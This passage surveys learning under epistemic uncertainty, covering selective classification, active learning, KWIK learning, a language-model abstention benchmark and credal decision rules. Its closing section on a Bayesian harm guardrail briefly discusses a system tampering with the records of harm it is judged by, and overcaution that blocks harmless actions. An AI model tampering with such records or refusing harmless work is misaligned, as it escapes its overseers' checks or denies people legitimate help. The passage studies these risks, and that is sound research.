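Young also offers a test of whether more data from the same source could help. If the training data contain no information about which hypothesis is right, the average mutual information cannot fall as the sample grows, so a clear fall shows that the data are informative. In simulations, the test detected informative data in all ten runs that had them and gave no false positives in the ten runs that did not. A flat curve is inconclusive because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also requires calculating the mutual information exactly, which is rarely possible outside artificial problems.

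### Reducible by which data?

The natural defence of the usual definition is that "reducible" means reducible by some possible data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, and an observation from region 1 is additional information. Young expects most practitioners to say they meant this, but argues that this reading abandons the second statement as written. If any data count, "reducible" covers exactly the uncertainty that the mutual information already measures, so the word adds nothing to the definition.

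The defence is reasonable as an account of what researchers mean, but "reducible" is only clear once someone has said which observations are allowed. "Some possible data" must exclude the outcome itself, because looking at a tossed coin removes all uncertainty about how it landed. It must also exclude new features, because a newcomer who started to record the colour of papayas would find their apparently random taste more predictable.

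Young's stronger argument is that some existing practices assume the literal definition, whether or not the people who use them would say so. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, and some researchers validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the data set grows. In region 1 of the example, these systems would waste their whole budget, and these researchers would reject a correct estimate.

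The literal definition remains in use. In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth*, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) study the labelling of points in a network, such as papers in a citation network. They require a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty to fall on average as the observed network grows, and eventually to vanish. The larger network must come from the same random process as the smaller one, because otherwise a growing network need not provide more information about the same problem.

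This requirement is consistent with Young's theorem because it applies to the average over points that the process generates, and regions the process never samples do not affect that average. Meneghini and colleagues also acknowledge that their criterion needs strong assumptions, and that misspecification and estimation bias can distort predictions without appearing in the epistemic estimate. The estimate can therefore fall to zero as the network grows while the predictions remain wrong.

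## Acting when consistent hypotheses disagree

When a learner detects that its consistent hypotheses disagree, it can decline to answer, ask someone for the label, or choose an action that is safe whichever hypothesis is right, instead of guessing. Researchers have proved guarantees for each option, but most of these guarantees assume that the hypothesis space contains the truth.

### Predicting only when all survivors agree

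A selective classifier combines a rule f that predicts labels with a rule g that decides for each input whether to use f or abstain. Its coverage is the probability that it predicts on a random input, and its risk is the average loss on the inputs where it predicts. A classifier that always abstains makes no mistakes, so a low risk means little unless the coverage is also known.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies classifiers that must never be wrong. Its strategy takes any member of the version space as f and uses it to predict only outside the region of disagreement, where all members agree. If the labels contain no noise and the hypothesis space contains the true rule, every prediction is correct, because the true rule is one of the members that agree. For data set A, the strategy predicts at seven of the ten grades of softness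 and abstains at 5, 6 and 7, so its coverage is 0.7 if all grades are equally common.

No other error-free strategy has higher coverage. Suppose a rival strategy, given data set A, also answers "tasty" at softness 6. Threshold 6 fits the same examples but makes papayas of that softness not tasty. On an island where 6 is the true threshold, the newcomer could collect the same data, and the rival would be wrong. The general proof applies this argument to any disputed input x. Suppose the truth is a surviving hypothesis that contradicts the rival at x, and that x has a small probability while the training inputs have the rest. The same training data can then arise, and when they do, the rival's risk is above zero.

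For a finite hypothesis space, El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage after n examples is at least

1 − [k log 2 + log(1/δ)] / n

where k is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. In Mitchell's water-sport example, k is 96, so the formula requires 1,391 examples to guarantee 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The standard bound needed only 198 examples to guarantee that any one consistent rule is wrong at most 5% of the time. Certainty costs more because the proof has to consider every group of hypotheses that might survive together, and there can be up to 2^k distinct regions of disagreement. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the true coverage is close to this bound, so no much better formula can hold for all finite spaces.

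With infinitely many hypotheses, the coverage can be zero for any amount of data. In their example, the hypotheses are straight lines in a plane, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. A new input on one arc lies slightly further out than the straight segment between its labelled neighbours. Some line can therefore separate it from them without misclassifying any training example, so the strategy abstains on every new input. If the inputs instead come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the coverage approaches 1 as the training data grows.

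### The disagreement coefficient

Worst cases say little about an ordinary problem. A quantity introduced by Steve Hanneke, the disagreement coefficient, gives a bound that depends on the hypotheses and on how common each input is. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, define it with a ball B(h, r), which contains every hypothesis that labels a random input differently from h with probability at most r. The coefficient of h is the largest value, over all r, of

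θ = (probability of the region where members of B(h, r) disagree) / r

Suppose softness has 1,000 equally common grades, with 1,001 possible thresholds. The thresholds within r of the true one lie up to 1,000r grades to either side, so together they disagree on a share 2r of the inputs, and θ is 2. Now suppose that at most one grade is tasty, and that in fact none is. Each rule that makes a single grade tasty differs from the truth on only 0.001 of the inputs, but every grade has a rule that calls it tasty, so the disagreement covers all the inputs and θ is 1,000. The newcomer then has to taste each grade to rule it out.

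Multiplying a bound on error by the coefficient θ gives a bound on abstention. If every surviving hypothesis has a risk of at most r, all of them lie in the ball of radius r around the truth, so the learner abstains with probability at most θr. After 1,000 examples, the standard bound for 1,001 thresholds gives r = 0.0099 with 95% confidence. The learner therefore abstains on at most 2% of inputs, whereas the formula for arbitrary finite spaces gives an upper bound of 70%.

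Another route to a bound is to count the training examples that matter. In data set A, the papayas of softness 4 and 8 leave the same version space as all four examples do. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proves that the probability of the region of disagreement is at most a constant times

[s + log(1/δ)] / n

where s is the largest number of examples needed in this way at any point during learning. For thresholds, s never exceeds two, so abstentions fall roughly as 1/n.

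### Abstaining with noisy labels

When labels are noisy, even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, and an error-free learner would usually have to abstain everywhere. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, set a weaker goal: wherever the learner predicts, it should do as well as the best hypothesis in the space. Their strategy keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within a tolerance of the lowest, and it predicts only where all of these agree. The tolerance is

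4 √(2[d log(2en/d) + log(8/δ)] / n)

where e ≈ 2.718 and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1.

The tolerance is wide enough that the set contains the best hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the learner's label matches the best hypothesis's label wherever all the members agree. The set is a Rashomon set whose tolerance shrinks as data accumulate, and the guarantee holds even if no hypothesis in the space is true.

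However, the method needs a lot of data. With 95% confidence, the tolerance for thresholds is 1.91 after 100 examples, which rules out no thresholds because error rates cannot exceed 1. The tolerance falls to 0.23 after 10,000 examples and to 0.026 after a million. Suppose the true threshold is 5 and one verdict in ten is wrong, so each misjudged grade adds 0.08 to the expected error. After 10,000 papayas, thresholds 3 to 7 typically remain, and the learner abstains at softness 4 to 7. After a million, it no longer needs to abstain.

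Gelbhart and El-Yaniv tightened the tolerance by making it depend on the error of the best hypothesis. When that error is close to zero, the tolerance falls roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. They also dropped a noise assumption that the earlier bound on abstentions required.

A learner can apply the original test to a single input x without listing any hypotheses. It first finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error, then the best one that gives x the opposite label. If the second fits the data almost as well as the first, the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener turned the difference in training error into a score and tested it on six medical data sets, with 100 training and 200 test cases in each of 500 runs. They could only approximate the best hypotheses, using linear classifiers. On five of the six data sets, declining cases by this score worked better than declining them by the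 usual one, the distance from the decision boundary. On the Pima diabetes data, the error fell steadily to zero as the classifier declined more cases using the new score, but it never fell below 8% with the usual score.

### Asking for a label

An input on which the learner abstains is also a good one to have labelled. In active learning, the learner chooses which unlabelled inputs a person should label. The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, requests a label only when hypotheses in the version space disagree, so Hanneke can turn any bound on the region of disagreement into a bound on the number of labels requested. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also link abstention to active learning when labels are noisy. They prove that abstentions fall quickly exactly when a related active learner needs exponentially fewer labels, apart from those that the noise makes unavoidable.

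Some disputed inputs are more informative than others. Query by committee, proposed by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky in 1992, selects inputs on which a small group of consistent hypotheses disagrees most. In its simplest form, the learner draws two hypotheses at random from the version space and asks for a label if they disagree. If a share p of the hypotheses in the version space predicts "tasty", the two disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For data set A, that is 0.5 at softness 6 and 0.375 at 5 and 7. If the true threshold is 5, tasting a papaya of softness 6 and then one of softness 5 identifies it. A newcomer who tastes papayas at random needs 15 more on average, because they must include both of those grades.

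The advantage over random examples grows as the learner narrows the interval that contains the threshold. If all remaining thresholds on a continuous scale are equally likely, each label requested by a committee of two gives 0.84 bits of information on average, however narrow the interval. A random example gives less and less information, because it is increasingly likely to fall outside the interval. Seung and colleagues found that, in this problem, the error falls exponentially with the number of queries but only as an inverse power of the number of random examples.

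When outcomes are noisy, a learner can waste queries on inputs whose labels are merely random. Ordinary uncertainty sampling selects the input whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Suppose one papaya has 100 similar ones in the training data, 50 of them tasty, and another has ten, six of them tasty. Ordinary sampling selects the first. Epistemic uncertainty sampling, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, compares the plausible support for each label. It assigns the first papaya an epistemic uncertainty of 0.18 and the second 0.29, so it selects the second, where one more label can change the prediction more.

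Li, Littman and Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning in 2008 for learners that must not make a serious mistake even while they are learning. The learner predicts when the plausible hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the label. If labels are noiseless, each label received this way rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times, which is ten times for the eleven thresholds. This limit holds even if an adversary picks the inputs.

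It doesn't help with infinitely many thresholds, because an adversary can always present another papaya from inside the disputed interval. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of inputs from a fixed source into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner is penalized for wrong predictions and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

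A simple strategy for thresholds with a known source shows why this helps. While the disputed interval has a probability above 1/T, where T is the length of the stream, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part in dispute. Each mistake then removes at least half of the interval's probability, so there are at most about log₂ T mistakes. Once the probability falls to 1/T or below, the learner abstains on every input inside the interval, and at most about one ordinary input is expected to fall there. For a stream of 1,000 inputs, the expected total of mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs is therefore at most about 11, no matter how many inputs the adversary inserts. Goel and colleagues prove that, when the learner knows the source, this total grows at most in proportion to d² log T for any space of VC dimension d. When the learner doesn't know the source,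 their bound for d = 1 is much weaker, at about √(T log T).

### Tanks and weather

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discussed a more general problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which they called "inductive ambiguity identification" after earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. They wanted a learner that notices when its training data leave the right answer open and asks a person only when necessary. They were thinking of systems that learn human preferences, which may meet situations unlike any in their training.

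Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the photographs of Soviet tanks show a sunny day and all those of American tanks a cloudy one, so the network has learned to separate them by brightness. The story isn't a documented experiment, but Taylor and colleagues add a case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich recalls from his own laboratory. The lab had photographed different kinds of insects on different days, and a classifier learned to tell them apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

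A learner that kept both the "tank type" and the "brightness" hypothesis would see them disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and could ask. Taylor and colleagues found that none of the available methods would do this reliably in a complex setting:

- Bayesian classifiers become uncertain in the right places only if their designers have included the right variables, such as how much the light matters.
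- Active learning methods usually assume very simple hypotheses, or test inputs from a source the learner could already sample during training. The second assumption fails if the Soviet army starts to disguise its tanks once the classifier is in use.
- Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. It needs assumptions almost as strong about the source of the data, and in some uses a single error is too many.
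- KWIK drops the assumption about the source, but efficient algorithms existed only for simple spaces, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few variables. It also needs a correct hypothesis in the space. An extension that relaxes this can require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Taylor and colleagues criticize KWIK and active learning mostly over scale and assumptions, and a better search for hypotheses addresses only part of that criticism. They also question whether a learner has to represent ambiguity as disagreement. It could instead hold one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. This distribution can record that the answers for two unseen tanks depend on each other. The untested coin is similar, because predictions about it differ from those about the fair coin only when they cover several tosses.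 Computing with a full joint distribution is intractable, so this approach would also need approximations.

### Language models and invented grammars

*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tests whether language models abstain when the evidence leaves a question open. Each of its 12,288 items describes a family of 256 small artificial languages, defined by eight yes-or-no features of vocabulary and grammar. A rule stated in the prompt narrows these to 128, and three dictionary entries narrow them to 16. The model must give the answer if all 16 languages agree on it and abstain otherwise. This is perfect selective classification with every hypothesis given to the model.

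The two items in each pair share the same evidence. In one pair, all 16 languages translate "helu" as "fox", so a model should answer the question about the word's meaning. Eight of the languages put the subject first in a sentence and eight put the verb first, so the model should abstain on the question about word order. A simple program that reads only the prompt gets every item right.

The main test used 1,536 items and eight set-ups of models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Whether a model answered had almost nothing to do with the evidence. In every set-up, the rates at which it answered answerable and unanswerable questions were within 0.017 of each other. Qwen2.5-7B answered everything, while Qwen2.5-32B abstained on about 97% of both kinds.

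Written reasoning helped a much larger model. The table gives the difference between the two answer rates, which would be 1 for a perfect model. It also gives a score that averages the share of correct answers on answerable questions and the share of abstentions on unanswerable ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0.5. The last column counts the groups of eight linked questions in which the model got all eight right.

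| Model | Written reasoning | Difference in answer rates | Score | Perfect groups, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | −0.005 | 0.408 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.431 | 0.671 | 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0 |

With written reasoning, the 235-billion-parameter model answered roughly 73% of the answerable questions and 30% of the unanswerable ones. It wrote about 5,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 13 when it had to reply directly. Using a larger model without reasoning did not help, and neither did adding reasoning to the smallest model.

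Xu and Guan tested open-weight models from a few families, none of them among the strongest models of 2026, and only four of the eight set-ups in the main test reliably followed the required format. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best current systems. The artificial languages also make the task unusually clean, because the prompt lists every hypothesis and contains no noise. A model that fails here does so even though it doesn't have to think of the hypotheses itself, which would be harder.

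### Choosing by the worst case

Sometimes a learner has to act with nobody to ask. When hypotheses predict probabilities, a credal decision rule uses the whole credal set to choose an action. Suppose buying a papaya gains 1 if it is tasty and loses 1 if it is not, while not buying gains nothing. The yellow papaya from the earlier comparison has a 0.30 to 0.70 chance of being tasty, so the expected gain from buying it is between −0.4 and 0.4.

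The best-known rule, Γ-maximin, picks the action with the best worst-case expectation, so it rules out buying. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, accepts any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some other action is better under every distribution. Both allow the shopper either to buy or not. For the green papaya, whose chance is at most 0.35, all three rule out buying.

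These rules compare expected results, so they can accept a severe risk if its probability is known. Löhr and colleagues therefore combined credal sets with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share τ of all losses. Their rule chooses the prediction p that minimises

the highest value, over all q in the credal set, of the average of max(ℓ(p, y) − v, 0) when y follows q

The cut-off v separates the worst losses from the rest, and losses below it count as zero. If the credal set contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary risk-averse prediction. If it contains every distribution, the rule guards against every possible outcome, regardless of the data.

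In their simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells and a longer one avoids them. The short route has the better expected reward, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash, or about 10% per cell if the cells are equally dangerous. A car that maximised expected reward always took the short route. A risk-averse car that trusted a single estimate also took it as long as its data contained no crash, because its estimated risk was then zero. With a crash rate of 10%, there is a 43% chance that eight passes over a cell will all be crash-free.

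The car that used credal sets never crashed, however few passes the data contained. After eight clean passes over each cell, its upper limit on the crash risk was 0.21 per cell, so the chance of a crash on the short route could be as high as about one half. Even when there was enough data to pin down the true risk, the car avoided that route because a 27% chance of a crash is too high under CVaR. Avoiding the route lowered its average reward throughout.

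On images of tissue with artificial defects, the method's CVaR was no higher than any other method's at every severity and every τ tested. Its average loss was slightly higher than the other methods' when the defects were mild and lower when they were severe.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same pessimism to decide when to block an AI system from acting. Suppose several theories fit the data and one of them is true. Averaging their estimates of the risk can understate it, because the false theories can outweigh the true one. The highest estimate is never below the true risk, since the true theory's estimate is among those compared.

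A "theory" here is a hypothesis that also gives each action a probability of harm. In practice, some theories fit the data much better than others, so the method needs a way to choose which ones to include.

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability, highest first. Keep a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction β of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. That combined posterior is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least β stays in.
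2. Show that the true hypothesis probably never drops out. Let π be its current posterior, p(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability under all hypotheses. Bayes' rule changes 1/π to (1/π) × m(z)/p(z). Since z really does follow p, the expected new value is (1/π) times the sum of m(z) over the observations that the truth allows. This sum is at most 1, so 1/π does not rise on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, such a quantity has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth therefore never falls below δ times its prior.
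3. Choose β below δ times the prior of the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth is then always in the set, and the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any member gives. The system blocks an action if this maximum exceeds a limit C.

The bound holds simultaneously for all actions and times, even if the observations are not independent. But nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so β must be chosen for the smallest prior probability that the true hypothesis might have.

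Data set B shows how cautious this can be. Harm here means eating a papaya that is not tasty. The eleven thresholds have equal priors of 1/11, so for 95% confidence β must be just below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. With one verdict in ten wrong, this β keeps thresholds 2 to 10 in the set. At softness 10, only threshold 10 predicts "not tasty", so the average risk is 2%. The bound is still 100%, because threshold 10 is in the set. Threshold 10 also predicts "not tasty" at every other grade, so the newcomer may not eat any papaya.

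Bengio and colleagues also derive a less demanding rule for independent observations from one source. It uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, so a rival can have the highest product only if it predicts at least as high a probability of harm. Their theorem does not give the amount of data needed, so a user cannot tell when the protection begins.

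They tested both rules in a game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses at the start. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, but the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a limit close to the best average reward the agent could expect, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 moves, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

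When β was close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When β was close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did a little better or a little worse than averaging the risk over the posterior. The game breaks the assumptions of the rule for independent data, but that rule was still as cautious as this one with a very low β.

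The theorem gives no guarantee for the intermediate settings. For 95% confidence, β would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and above 1/1,024 there is no guarantee at any confidence level. With a large β, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The number of explosions also depends on the limit C. Even a rule that used the true hypothesis led to many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per move, because 25 such moves give a 93% chance of at least one.

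Another difficulty is that the system may never observe harm directly, only what a sensor or a person records. As long as the recording works, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so the relative probability of the two hypotheses doesn't change. With a small enough β, both probably stay in the set. A system that treats tampering with the records as harmful can then avoid the first instance of tampering, whereas one that followed only the more probable hypothesis might not.

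Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because a simple hypothesis may fit the data, however much there is, and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, which would give the system evidence against needlessly pessimistic hypotheses. It is also hard to find the most pessimistic hypothesis that fits the data outside a toy problem. If a search through neural networks misses the hypothesis that predicts the most harm, the calculated limit on risk may be lower than the true risk.
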